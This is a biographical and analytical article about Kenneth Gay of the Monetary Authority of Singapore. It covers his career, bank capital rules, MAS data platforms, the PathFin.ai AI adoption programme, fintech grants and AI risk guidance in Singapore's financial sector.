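# Kenneth Gay, Chief FinTech Officer at the Monetary Authority of Singapore

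## Education and career at MAS up to 2024

Kenneth Gay has been Chief FinTech Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and head of its FinTech and Innovation Group since 1 February 2025. Before that, he spent two decades at MAS working on misconduct cases, foreign reserves, bank capital rules and, most recently, the data and AI tools that MAS staff use.

Gay has worked in all three of MAS's roles, which many countries give to separate bodies. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, a profile by the data vendor ZE, describes each of them. As central bank, MAS manages the exchange rate, the official foreign reserves and the supply of cash to banks. It manages inflation through the exchange rate, whereas the US Federal Reserve uses an interest rate. In 2026 it responded to rising prices by having the Singapore dollar strengthen faster, as MAS explained in remarks republished by the Bank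 for International Settlements, which serves central banks. As regulator, it supervises banks, insurers, financial advisers and stock exchanges. It also promotes Singapore as a financial centre by helping the industry to build infrastructure, adopt technology and train people. In *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2024/2025*, MAS's managing director said he would cover the same three areas (Chia, 2025). MAS answers to the Prime Minister's Office, and its chairman is Gan Kim Yong, a deputy prime minister, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*.

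Most public information about Gay's career comes from one short profile, which conference organisers publish in the same words. It appears in Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Kenneth Gay* and on the website of the Point Zero Forum, a finance conference. According to the profile, which contains no dates, he holds a BA in Economics and an MA in International Relations, both from the University of Chicago.

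The only source for Gay's dates of study is The Org's *Kenneth Gay*, an entry in a commercial directory of company staff. It lists his undergraduate studies as running from January 2001 to December 2004 and his master's as ending in the same month. At the end of October 2024, MAS stated that Gay had been there "for over 20 years", in an announcement reprinted as Markets Media's *MAS Establishes Global Finance & Technology Network* (2024). That means he joined no later than October 2004, so the two accounts can both be exact only if he joined before finishing his degrees. The most likely explanation is that The Org holds only the years, since such databases often print January for the start and December for the end. A degree finished in the first half of 2004 would fit MAS's count. The degrees themselves are not in doubt. None of the public profiles mentions a job outside MAS, and these dates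 leave hardly any room for one after university.

### Enforcement, reserves and financial stability

The profile lists Gay's posts in reverse chronological order, so the last two, in reserves management and enforcement, are presumably his earliest, though it is unknown which came first. The wording "served in" suggests that he headed neither.

Enforcement staff investigate suspected breaches of the laws that MAS administers. Gillian Tan set up a dedicated Enforcement Department and led it from 2016 to 2019, according to Singapore International Energy Week's *Gillian Tan*. Gay's profile mentions only the enforcement "function", so his time there may have come before the department existed. As a more recent example of the work, MAS opened 163 reviews and investigations between July 2023 and December 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Outlines Enforcement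 Priorities for 2025–26* (2025). Of these, 58 concerned market misconduct such as insider trading and false trading, 19 concerned unlicensed regulated business, and 16 concerned the rules against money laundering and terrorism financing.

Reserves management is part of MAS's work as a central bank. A central bank that steers its currency needs foreign assets, which it sells to support the currency and buys to hold it down. Reserves managers decide which assets to hold, weighing each asset's return against its safety and how quickly they could sell it.

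Gay then rose to head two functions, international financial relations and financial stability surveillance. International financial relations covers MAS's dealings with foreign authorities and with the bodies in which regulators agree on common standards. Surveillance means looking for weaknesses across the financial system that examining one bank at a time would miss, such as many lenders depending on the same borrowers. MAS publishes such findings in its annual Financial Stability Review. In the 2023 edition, MAS warned that persistently high interest rates could expose fragilities built up during the pandemic, the South China Morning Post reported. MAS had a Macroprudential Surveillance Department by 2018, when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reviewed Singapore. No public source connects Gay with that department by name or dates his time in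 surveillance.

### Prudential policy

He next headed the Prudential Policy Department, which writes MAS's capital and liquidity standards for banks, decides how Singapore implements Basel III and contributes to international policy forums. Basel III is a set of standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of national regulators, drew up after the 2008 financial crisis. Singapore is a member of the committee.

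Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from shareholders and that the bank need not repay, so losses fall on it before they reach depositors. Basel III sets a minimum for the ratio

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets,

in which each asset counts for more or less according to its risk. Suppose a bank has lent S$100 billion to companies at a weight of 100% and holds S$50 billion of government bonds at a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are S$100 billion, and the basic Basel minimum of 8% obliges it to have S$8 billion of capital, before any extra buffers. A second measure, the leverage ratio, compares capital with the bank's total exposures and ignores the weights, which protects against weights that turn out to be wrong.

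A bank can also fail while it is solvent, if depositors want their money faster than it can sell what it owns. The liquidity coverage ratio deals with this danger:

high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%.

The bank must be able to turn these assets into cash with little or no loss. Finance Magnates' *Monetary Authority of Singapore issues consultation paper on Basel III liquidity risk* reports that MAS proposed starting at 60% in January 2015 and adding ten percentage points each year until the full requirement applied in 2019.

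MAS took longer to implement the last round of Basel III. The Basel Committee finished most of it in December 2017. MAS consulted on its implementation in 2019 and planned to start on 1 January 2022 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS issues consultation paper on “Proposed Implementation of the Final Basel III*, 2019). The proposals included an output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. MAS published the resulting rulebook, Notice 637, in September 2023. It sets the capital ratios and the methods for calculating them, requires each bank to assess its own capital needs under supervisory review, and prescribes what banks must disclose (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS issues revised MAS Notice 637 on risk based capital adequacy requirements*, 2023). The notice took effect on 1 July 2024 (Regulation Asia, *Monetary Authority of Singapore*),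 two and a half years later than first planned.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Gay's work. The Org's dates begin in April 2019, shortly before the consultation. If he took over Prudential Policy then, he was in charge when the consultation opened. He was running another department by the time MAS issued the final notice. The job also leaves limited room to devise rules specific to Singapore. MAS's chairman told parliament that its capital rules are in line with the committee's standards, in Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Risk-Based Capital Adequacy Requirements* (2023).

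### The Enterprise Knowledge Department

Gay next ran a department that MAS described as "newly-formed" on 6 April 2020, in a statement reprinted by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Appoints New Assistant Managing Director* (2020). MAS tasked the department with strengthening knowledge and data management. The new assistant managing director, Celine Sia, oversaw it along with two economics departments. finews.asia's *MAS Names Head of Newly Created Unit* also reported the department's creation.

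The Org gives a single span, April 2019 to February 2025, for Gay's time at both Prudential Policy and Enterprise Knowledge. He cannot have headed Enterprise Knowledge in 2019, because MAS formed the department in 2020. The Org has probably combined two consecutive posts, and no public source dates the move between them. The firm evidence starts in 2023, when Singapore FinTech Festival's *Kenneth Gay* introduced him as executive director of Enterprise Knowledge. He held the same title in a BIS report of June 2024, and MAS confirmed in October 2024 that he would keep the post until 31 January 2025. He therefore took over between April 2020 and the 2023 festival.

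The department's policy work covered data strategy, which means deciding what information an institution needs and how to organise it, and data governance, which means deciding who may use the information, under what rules, and who is responsible for its quality. The more routine part of this work is keeping a library and records, which Singapore Government Directory's *Economic Policy Group* includes under knowledge management at MAS. Gay's staff also designed platforms and applications for central bankers and for supervisors, who check on financial institutions.

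Others at MAS were doing so too. The Asian Banker's *MAS sets up data analytics group* (2017) reported that MAS had formed a Data Analytics Group in March 2017 under a chief data officer, David Hardoon. ASIFMA's *Vincent Loy*, a conference speaker profile, describes a later Data Analytics Department in a separate Technology Group. In October 2023 Lawrence Wong, then MAS's chairman, told parliament about several AI tools, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One searched trading data for signs of collusion or manipulation to help enforcement officers prioritise cases. Another identified financial advisers' representatives who seemed more likely to mis-sell products, and a third read reports from financial institutions and flagged passages for supervisors. Wong did not say which department had built the tools,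 and the Technology Group is at least as likely to have done so as Gay's.

### Platforms for supervisors

Gay is more closely linked to Project Ellipse, a platform that MAS developed with the BIS Innovation Hub, the BIS's technology arm, which has a centre in Singapore. The project began in 2021 and produced a prototype in March 2022. Supervisors had been relying on fixed-template returns from banks, which contain only past data. Ellipse combined such data with news articles in one system and used machine learning to look for connected risks and changes in sentiment, so that it could alert supervisors to a bank that needed a closer look. Ho Hern Shin, MAS's deputy managing director for supervision, said in the release from BIS (2022) that MAS was adapting the prototype for its own use.

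Ellipse was built on the Data and Knowledge Platform, which MAS was developing itself, according to BIS's *Ellipse and the Data and Knowledge Platform*. The BIS opened the code to other authorities. Under the rules in BIS's *Ellipse and DKP Collaboration Community*, MAS is lead maintainer, responsible for the quality of the shared code and for reviewing each proposed change before it goes in. The BIS documents credit MAS as a whole. Enterprise Knowledge probably built the platform, given its remit and Gay's later papers on the platform, but none of those papers states this.

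Project Viridis, a climate-risk tool built on the same platform, is the clearest dated example of work under Gay. BIS's June 2024 report, *Project Viridis*, lists him as a contributor, together with three members of his department's Data Governance and Transformation Division. The tool combines the data a supervisor already holds on each bank's exposures to its borrowers with climate data about those borrowers. Some of the climate data concern the move to a low-carbon economy. Multiplying a company's emissions by an assumed carbon price, for example, gives a first estimate of what climate policy could cost it. Other data concern physical damage, and Viridis places a borrower's factories and other assets on a map of hazards such as floods and heatwaves. A supervisor can then see whether several banks have lent to the same vulnerable companies.

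The data are weaker than the maps may suggest. The hazard data that the BIS report discusses come in cells of about 50 by 50 kilometres, too coarse to tell a factory on a riverbank from one on a hill. Forward-looking data on borrowers' insurance did not exist. A journal article that Gay co-wrote about the tool, *Project Viridis* (Ramanathan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges such limits. It calls the tool's assessments "roughly right" and leaves the interpretation to supervisors. It gives no example of a supervisor acting on what the tool showed.

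### Generative AI inside MAS

Gay's profile also credits him with work on "enterprise GenAI", meaning generative AI for an organisation's own staff. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. It appeals to supervisors mainly because it can summarise and answer questions about long documents, which earlier statistical tools handled poorly. In his October 2023 reply, Wong still listed it among the technologies MAS would explore.

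At a Singapore FinTech Festival in 2023 or 2024, Gay, then head of Enterprise Knowledge, said MAS was already using generative AI. GFTN's *GenAI in Action*, a summary published by the festival's organisers, gives his example of a fast-moving geopolitical or economic event, during which the technology can track scenarios and help assess what may follow. He said MAS staff were getting timely updates and risk evaluations this way, which freed them for higher-level decisions. The summary contains no figures on use or accuracy. Susan Slocum, formerly of the Reserve Bank of Australia, was more cautious on the same panel. She said test runs of three uses had suggested that generative AI might not yet be reliable enough for every supervisory task.

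Gay's department also involved other authorities in the experiment. By the time he co-wrote *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025), the group sharing the Ellipse code had grown to 19 institutions, including the European Central Bank and Bank Indonesia. In June 2024 MAS and the BIS centre ran a three-and-a-half-day hackathon for the group, where more than 50 people from 15 institutions built prototypes with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One team worked on summarising banks' financial statements. Another made a newsletter of selected articles on topics such as credit risk, and the Philippine central bank's team built an assistant that answers supervisors' questions and is meant to check bank documents against regulations. Afterwards the organisers gave the code to all members.

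Hoffmann and colleagues do not report how well any of the prototypes performed, and the many further uses they list, from fraud detection to stress testing, are only possibilities. They name accuracy, bias and the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output as problems that supervisors would have to solve. The paper was written for a workshop at the Bank of Italy in February 2025, by which time Gay, a co-author, was Chief FinTech Officer.

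## Appointment as Chief FinTech Officer and the work of his group

On 30 October 2024, MAS announced that it was promoting Gay to Chief FinTech Officer to replace Sopnendu Mohanty. Mohanty was leaving to run the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), a not-for-profit organisation that MAS was founding to promote financial technology, or fintech, around the world.

Gay became Chief FinTech Officer (Designate) on 6 November 2024 while still running the Enterprise Knowledge Department, according to the announcement that Markets Media reprinted. He took over fully from Mohanty on 1 February 2025, the day Mohanty became GFTN's group chief executive. Mohanty remained an adviser to his former group at MAS.

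Mohanty joined MAS in August 2015, when it formed the group, after 12 years at Citibank. His last job there was running the bank's global network of consumer innovation labs, according to WatersTechnology's *Singapore’s MAS Appoints Former Citi Head To Lead New Fintech Group*. Gay, by contrast, was a career MAS official with a background in regulation and data. Managing director Chia Der Jiun did not explain why he had picked Gay, but the choice may reflect a change in what MAS wanted from the post. In its announcement, MAS described the first phase of Singapore's fintech growth as "driven by experimentation", and Chia spoke of a new phase of "scaling up".

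He said he wanted Gay to work on payments innovation, asset tokenisation, AI and quantum applications. Tokenisation means recording money or assets as digital units on a shared ledger, where their owners can transfer them and settle trades.

GFTN took on much of the promotional work. It grew out of Elevandi, a company MAS set up in 2021 to organise the Singapore FinTech Festival, an annual conference with about 65,000 participants. GFTN (2024) planned to run such conferences in more countries, advise authorities in developing countries, offer digital services to small firms and invest in start-ups. Its chairman is Ravi Menon, who led MAS from 2011 to 2023. GFTN is not-for-profit but operates through two commercial subsidiaries, one of which is its investment arm, according to Blockhead's *Ex-MAS Fintech Chief Sopnendu Mohanty Takes Helm at GFTN* (2025).

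### The group's place in MAS

The FinTech and Innovation Group is part of the Markets and Development side of MAS. The Singapore Government Directory's *Fintech and Innovation Group* describes it as responsible for "regulatory policies and development strategies" for technology and innovation. Gay's speaker profile, which the Global Inclusive Growth Summit published for a conference in November 2026, mentions only the development strategies. It also lists competitiveness first among the group's aims, whereas the directory starts with managing risks.

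The directory's wording is almost the same as MAS's 2015 description of the group, so it may be out of date. Alternatively, the profile may give a shortened version of the remit for a conference audience. The difference matters because a group with both tasks would help write rules for the technologies it promotes.

Gay's group and the supervisors of financial institutions have worked under different deputy managing directors. When MAS made Leong Sing Chiong deputy managing director for markets and development, he took charge of the fintech group, currency operations, the foreign reserves and the promotion of Singapore as a financial centre, The Edge Singapore reported. Ho Hern Shin was the deputy managing director in charge of supervision. Central Banking's *MAS shakes up senior management* covered Ho's appointment.

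MAS also has a Financial Infrastructure & Artificial Intelligence Office. Its head, Alan Lim, moderates the Singapore FinTech Festival session *AI Pathfinders in Finance*, which is about PathFin.ai, the MAS programme through which firms share AI uses that have worked for them. Given its subject, the office is probably part of Gay's group, though neither the festival nor the government directory confirms this.

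It is less clear who checks how banks and insurers use AI. The most likely candidates are the supervision departments on Ho's side of MAS, with help from technology specialists. According to an older report in Frontier Enterprise, MAS's Technology Group supported financial supervision, so its head reported to the deputy managing director for supervision as well as the one for corporate development. That report does not mention AI. Gay's group has no publicly stated role in inspecting individual firms.

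### Payments

One example of the payments work is PayNow, an instant transfer service that lets people pay with a phone number instead of a bank account number. It works alongside SGQR, a common QR code that shops display for several payment apps. More than 90% of businesses in Singapore had adopted PayNow or SGQR by November 2025, according to Chia (2025) in *Creating the future of finance*. By then customers could also use PayNow and QR payments in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Chia described scanning an Indonesian QR code at small shops in Bali with his Singapore bank app, which displayed the exchange rate and paid the shop at once.

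The Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), not Gay's group, administers PayNow, while MAS shares responsibility for SGQR with another government agency (MAS and ABS, 2025). Four organisations in all managed the country's eight payment schemes, which also include bank transfers and cheque clearing. In June 2025, MAS and ABS incorporated the Singapore Payments Network to bring the eight schemes under one administrator and to work with MAS on national payments strategy. MAS has also planned an upgrade of PayNow, according to *Singapore to upgrade PayNow, launch new finance institute to drive innovation* (Tan, 2026).

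Gay probably sits on the Payments Network's board. The 2025 release proposed a board of 11 and reserved one of MAS's two seats for its Chief FinTech Officer, without naming him. Tan (2026), in *Singapore Payments Network appoints CEO, board*, reported that the network announced its first board in October 2026, led by Jacqueline Loh of MAS, and said it would begin operating in early 2027. Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡支付网络公司委核心领导团队 治理全国支付系统并推动创新* (2026) described a board with two people from MAS, one from each of the three local banks, one each from ABS and the Singapore FinTech Association, and four independent directors. This is the same make-up as in the 2025 plan, which suggests that Gay took the second MAS seat. But the newspaper named only Loh, so his membership is unconfirmed.

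### Tokenisation and quantum technology

In the same November 2025 speech, Chia announced a trial that was part of the tokenisation work. Three Singapore banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, made overnight loans to one another and settled them in a digital Singapore dollar that MAS had issued for the trial. This was a wholesale central bank digital currency, which only financial institutions can use.

Banks already settle large payments with one another in central bank money because it carries no risk that a private issuer will fail. Trading on a shared ledger needs equally safe money. If the asset and the money are both on the ledger, a program can exchange them in one step, so neither side has to deliver first. Chia said MAS would next sell tokenised MAS bills, which are short-term securities, to dealers who would pay in the same digital currency.

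He gave no figure for the size of the loans and acknowledged that tokenised assets had not yet reached "escape velocity". One obstacle is that banks are building separate networks, so a bond issued on one may be unusable on another. To prevent this, Project Guardian, which MAS began with industry partners in 2022 to test tokenised currencies, funds and bonds, now also develops common standards. Tokenised markets were still a priority a year later, when the keynote *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026) covered both them and AI agents.

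MAS's interest in quantum technology is partly defensive. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank data and payments, so banks need to replace that encryption before such a machine exists. In July 2024, before Gay's appointment, MAS promised up to S$100 million more in grants for quantum technology and AI and created a separate funding track for quantum projects, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS commits up to S$100 million to support quantum and AI capabilities* (2024). In his 2025 speech, Chia mentioned a financial institution's new innovation centre that would develop quantum-safe encryption, but he did not say whether the grants had helped pay for it.

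Chia credited all these projects to MAS and its partners. Gay's group probably leads much of MAS's work on them, since the projects fall within the fields Chia assigned to Gay, but Chia did not mention the group in the speech or separate its work from that of other departments.

### Innovation funding

MAS committed S$220 million over three years to fintech on 31 August 2026, as Malay Mail (2026) reported. The money goes through the fourth phase of its Financial Sector Technology and Innovation Scheme, known as FSTI 4.0. Chmiel (2026), in *Singapore Puts $173 Million Behind Its Next Fintech Push*, described its six tracks:

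| Track | What MAS pays | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Projects using AI, shared ledgers or quantum technology | Up to 50% of costs | S$1 million, over 24 months |
| AI products listed on PathFin.ai | 50% of costs | S$200,000 for a Singapore-based supplier, S$100,000 for one based abroad |
| Infrastructure and platforms for the whole industry | Up to 70% of costs | 24 months |
| Centres of excellence | Up to 50% of staff costs for citizens, 25% for others; up to 50% of other costs | 24 months for staff costs |
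| Growth of finalists in MAS's fintech competition | A grant of up to S$500,000 | Finalists only |
| Internships | 80% of the monthly stipend | S$1,000 a month, for up to 12 months |

Because the limit is lower for foreign suppliers, a bank that buys a S$300,000 AI product on PathFin.ai gets S$150,000 back if the supplier is based in Singapore and S$100,000 if it is not, assuming the full price qualifies. The scheme is therefore industrial policy as well as support for better technology. MAS also excludes routine upgrades and projects that firms develop mainly outside Singapore.

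Chmiel calculated that the new budget was 46.7% larger than the S$150 million for the previous phase, which ran from 2023 to 2026. That comparison leaves out up to S$100 million for quantum technology and AI, which came on top of the S$150 million, according to The Straits Times' *Financial services sector to get up to S$100 million in MAS grants*. In total, MAS had made up to S$250 million available, and the new budget is 12% smaller than that. MAS may not have spent all of the extra money, so a comparison of actual spending could look different.

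Chmiel also reported that the scheme had supported more than 350 projects and over 30 centres of excellence since 2015. These totals show how widely MAS has spread the money, but not how many projects stayed in use after the grants ended or how many firms would have gone ahead without them. It is also unclear from the reports which part of MAS chooses the recipients. MAS opened the scheme in June 2015, two months before it formed the fintech group.

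### Promoter and regulator

MAS gives grants to financial institutions that it also supervises. An authority in this position could be slow to act on a risk if acting would discredit a project it had funded, and even the suspicion of this could damage its reputation.

The International Monetary Fund's *Singapore Financial System Stability Assessment* (2019) largely supported MAS's approach, finding "a good balance" between promoting innovation and protecting stability, investors and the integrity of the system. Fintech firms had mostly worked with existing institutions or served markets abroad, so they did not appear to add much risk to the system as a whole. Since the IMF's previous assessment in 2013, Singapore had also amended the law that governs MAS so that supervision takes precedence over development if the two conflict.

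That rule helps only if someone at MAS recognises the conflict, and the IMF still called for "continued vigilance". Its specific concern was outsourcing, where a bank hands part of its work to an outside company. The IMF wanted MAS to state formally and clearly that it could require advance notice of an important outsourcing deal if it doubted that the bank was managing the risk well. With notice, a supervisor can object before the bank depends on the supplier. The advice is more relevant now because FSTI 4.0 pays banks to buy AI products from outside companies and gives them six months to start using them.

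MAS welcomed the assessment and promised to review the recommendations and take "appropriate measures", according to The Asian Banker's *IMF reaffirms Singapore’s financial sector oversight as “among the best globally”*. Menon, then managing director, added that keeping regulation and supervision relevant was "always work-in-progress".

There is a practical case for MAS both promoting and supervising fintech. It runs a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on real customers while MAS relaxes some of its rules. MAS can relax those rules because it is the supervisor, and it has more reason to do so because it also promotes fintech. The menus on its website list the sandbox under both regulation and development, as seen on the page for *Singapore Payments Network Appoints Key Leadership Team* (2026). Chia defended the approach in 2025, saying that MAS had tried to recognise the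 benefits of technology as well as its risks, and to regulate in proportion to the risk.

The IMF's favourable assessment dates from 2019, when banks were not yet using generative AI on any scale and GFTN did not exist. The IMF's more recent *Singapore* (2026) comes from its regular consultations on the economy and is not a new stability assessment. When GFTN started, Leong was both its deputy chairman and the MAS deputy managing director in charge of markets and development. Mohanty was to advise Gay's group while running an organisation that invests in fintech start-ups, some of which could need MAS licences or apply for its grants. These overlapping roles give MAS a reason to publish who decides on grants and licences, and when an official or adviser with ties to GFTN must step aside, though they are not evidence of favouritism.

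## 2025: helping financial institutions adopt AI

Gay has spoken in more detail about PathFin.ai, also called the Pathfinder programme, than about any of MAS's other work on AI. MAS launched it in July 2025, five months after he became Chief FinTech Officer, so that financial institutions already using AI tools could share what they had learned.

His fullest public account of the programme is an interview with The Edge Singapore, in which he named three gaps: firms cannot see which AI tools have worked elsewhere, they lack the expertise to install them, and the industry's knowledge is scattered. He made much the same diagnosis in a 2026 talk in London hosted by CFTE, a training company, whose *From AI Ambition to AI Adoption* summed it up as "a navigation problem".

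Some large firms need little help adopting AI. Chia said that more than 30 financial institutions had AI teams in Singapore by July 2025, and that several of those teams served their companies worldwide. PathFin.ai is for firms at an earlier stage. MAS also has a reason to help them, since Chia expected AI to become a "competitive differentiator" between financial centres as well as between firms.

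A shared library helps less with the lack of expertise than with the first and third of Gay's gaps. A small insurer that reads about a good claims tool still needs someone who can connect the tool to its records and test it. The programme therefore works with training providers, whose courses match the tools firms choose.

MAS also supports staff training outside PathFin.ai, together with the Institute of Banking and Finance, the industry's training body. DBS, OCBC and UOB promised to teach all 35,000 of their employees in Singapore basic AI skills within one to two years, and had trained more than half by October 2025, according to a speech by MAS's deputy chairman (Chee, 2025). Prudential was preparing 11 compliance and technology security staff for wider jobs that include AI governance. These are big companies, and a payments firm with 30 employees would struggle to release that many for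 training.

### How a tool enters the library

Gay said the industry selects the use cases and MAS facilitates. A firm with an AI tool in live use, rather than in a pilot, must show measurable results and share them with its peers, who then judge whether the tool would suit them.

The use cases go into an online knowledge hub, which Chee launched on 9 October 2025. Its first entries covered sales and marketing, customer operations, risk management, and engineering and technology. A month later, Chia described two of the listed tools. One helps companies manage cash in several currencies, and the other processes insurance claims from start to finish.

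Live use is a sensible condition, because a tool that does well in a demonstration can fail on a bank's own untidy data. Measurable results are harder to interpret. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses AI to draft reports on how its clients became rich. Chee said the tool had cut preparation time from ten days to one hour, though he did not say whether it was in the library. Banks write these reports to keep out criminal money, and the time saved does not show whether the AI drafts reveal as many suspicious cases as the old ones. MAS had announced action against nine financial institutions for breaching anti-money-laundering rules a few months earlier. Another bank considering such a tool would want to know its error rate as well as its speed.

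The library's second weakness is that MAS set it up to collect successes. If ten firms try a tool and it works at two, a reader may find two encouraging entries and nothing about the other eight. Firms may also keep their best tools to themselves, especially if Chia is right that AI will give some of them an edge over the rest.

Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, because a listing in the library is good publicity. They can register for the programme too, according to Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Launches AI Knowledge Exchange Program* (2025), which names Amazon Web Services among the participants, alongside banks such as HSBC and Goldman Sachs. When the Australian company Centelon got its automation product Finnate into the library, its chief executive called the listing "a signal of operational trust". The press release, Centelon's *Finnate listed on MAS Pathfinder Programme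 after independent review and verification* (2026), describes a multi-stage review of the product's technical design and its use by existing clients, including direct checks with those clients, but does not name the reviewer. It also suggests that financial institutions could cite the listing in their own checks on Centelon.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone has to confirm that a tool is in live use and that its results are real, and the supplier's clients are the obvious people to ask. But Gay described firms learning from one another and judging for themselves, whereas Centelon presents the listing as a mark of approval. A busy compliance officer could easily take it as one, particularly with MAS's name on the programme.

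MAS grants now cover half the cost of listed AI products, up to a limit, which makes that reading more natural. A listing makes a product cheaper to buy than an unlisted rival, and whoever decides on listings also influences where public money goes, so in that respect MAS now does more than facilitate.

In November 2025, Chia announced a companion initiative, BuildFin.ai, for shared problems that have no existing solution for firms to copy. It brings financial institutions together with technology companies and research institutes. Its first problem was Singlish, the local form of English, which existing language models did not handle well enough. A*STAR, a government research agency, was to work with financial institutions on a model that transcribes customer conversations in Singlish and in the mix of languages and dialects that Singaporeans speak. Banks have good reason to pool their data,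 since together they have more recordings than any one bank has.

### Growth in participants

Chia announced PathFin.ai on 15 July 2025 with 20 financial institutions from banking, insurance, capital markets and payments. The programme had more than 80 by 9 October, when Chee launched the knowledge hub. Caproasia reported the October event as the launch of the programme itself, which is probably why both figures are in circulation for the number of institutions at launch.

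Chia said in his festival speech that the number had passed 100 by 13 November 2025. On 25 June 2026 MAS put it at more than 200, in a statement reported by Singapore Law Watch. This tenfold increase in less than a year shows that the programme is easy to join and that firms are interested, but the count treats firms that have only browsed the library the same as those that have contributed or installed a tool. The number of tools that firms adopted because of PathFin.ai would be a better measure of whether the gaps Gay described are closing.

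The June statement also announced a new body, the Future of Finance Institute, which builds on PathFin.ai and other joint programmes with the industry. It will add sandboxes for testing new technology and toolkits for installing it, which could help with the shortage of expertise. Firms will still use PathFin.ai to look for proven tools, according to Chia's *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

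### Responsibility when a tool fails

In the Edge interview, Gay said that if a listed tool fails or turns out to be biased, responsibility stays entirely with each firm that uses it.

There is a good case for this, because the firm decides what to use the tool for, which data to feed it and how closely staff check its output. Any of these choices can make a sound tool harmful. Suppose a bank whose customers mostly have salaried jobs lists a tool for assessing loan applications. A second bank, with many self-employed customers, installs it and finds that it rejects people who would have repaid. The first bank's results were accurate, and only the second bank could have discovered the problem.

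Fairness also depends partly on the firm's own definition, so a tool could count as fair at one insurer but not at another. Under the AI risk guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025, firms should define what counts as a "fair" outcome and have controls against harmful bias, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

If MAS shared responsibility for listed tools, firms would have less reason to test them, and banks could blame their own supervisor for their mistakes. A clear rule that banks are responsible also helps customers, who can hold their bank to account without finding out who wrote its software. MAS kept to this position in its final guidelines, issued in October 2026. They make financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services even when another company supplies it, as reported in CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS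 guidelines* (2026).

PathFin.ai is meant for firms that, by Gay's account, lack expertise. A firm that needs help to install an AI tool will probably also struggle to test one for bias. It is likely to rely on the experience of firms that adopted AI earlier, but the rule gives those firms no duty towards it.

Gay's answer also leaves unclear whether a firm that finds a serious fault has to tell the programme, whether the programme would warn other users, and who can withdraw an entry from the library. A firm may prefer to keep quiet about a fault because admitting it could upset customers and attract supervisors' attention. But a warning would be more useful to the other members than another success story. Airlines and their regulators have long shared reports of near misses for this reason, and the programme, which has more than 200 members, could do something similar without changing who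 is legally responsible.

If dozens of institutions adopt the same tool because it is in the library, a fault in it could affect all of them at once. No single firm is responsible for this risk, and each could have tested the tool properly for its own purposes without knowing how many others depended on it. Gay dealt with such shared weaknesses in his earlier work on financial stability. MAS is well placed to track how many institutions use each tool, since it runs the programme and supervises its members, but public descriptions of PathFin.ai do not mention such monitoring.

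### The partnership with the UK

On 12 November 2025, during the Singapore FinTech Festival, MAS and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the UK-Singapore AI-in-Finance Partnership. The aim is to help suppliers of AI tools in each country expand into the other, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

Both regulators agreed to test AI tools jointly, share what they learn as regulators and hold events where firms present their work. They also planned discussions on responsible AI, Entrepreneur reported. MAS contributes PathFin.ai to the partnership and the FCA a similar programme, AI Spotlight, through which firms can apply to take part in joint events. Applicants must explain how their product supports safe and responsible innovation in both markets. The FCA also promised to post a financial services attaché to the British High Commission in Singapore, its first permanent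 presence in the country.

These are modest commitments. In its release, the FCA does not say when the first joint test will take place, how many tools the regulators will examine or whether they will publish the results. Nor does it promise that one regulator will accept the other's findings, so a Singapore company whose tool does well in a joint test would presumably still have to convince British banks that it meets British rules. Firms gain an introduction to possible customers, and the regulators get an early look at products that may soon reach their markets. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, stressed the commercial side, calling the partnership "a corridor for growth", according to finews.asia's *Singapore and UK Form Artificial Intelligence Partnership*.

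Gay also expected the partnership to improve adoption, but put more weight on safety. In a statement quoted in Insurance Business' *Singapore and UK regulators launch AI finance partnership*, he said finance was moving from experiments to enterprise use, "and from individual models to connected, agentic systems". He said MAS's priority was to ensure that adoption was "both safe and scalable".

"Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with limited human direction. A chatbot can tell a customer which bill is due, whereas an agent can pay it. Chia said in the same week that financial institutions were beginning to use agents for whole processes, such as taking a loan application from first assessment to approval. Others were developing agents to gather information and carry out transactions for consumers.

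Agents make it harder to combine safety and scale. An employee who reads an AI-written draft can correct a mistake before it does harm, but an agent may have approved a loan or sent money before anyone notices the mistake. If agents are connected, one may also act on another's mistake. Chia nevertheless argued that safety helps adoption to spread, because the strength of a firm's controls is one of the main factors in how fast it can introduce AI and how much freedom it can give an agent. Financial institutions had told MAS that they wanted clearer rules, which supports Chia's view, since a bank that does not know what its supervisor will accept has good reason to keep its agents in a pilot.

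Gay's rule on responsibility is harder to apply when a customer gives a technology company's agent access to a bank account than when the bank chooses the agent itself, because the bank has neither selected nor tested the customer's agent. Goh (2026) reported in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that by November 2026 MAS was advising consumers not to give agents their login details and planned a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanging trusted information between customers' agents and financial institutions.

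## 2026: managing the risks of AI in finance

On 20 March 2026, MAS published the MindForge AI Risk Management Toolkit, a set of guides to help financial institutions find, rate and control the risks of AI. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, investment firms and other partners developed it, and Gay commented publicly on behalf of MAS, according to the release *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (Mondo Visione, 2026).

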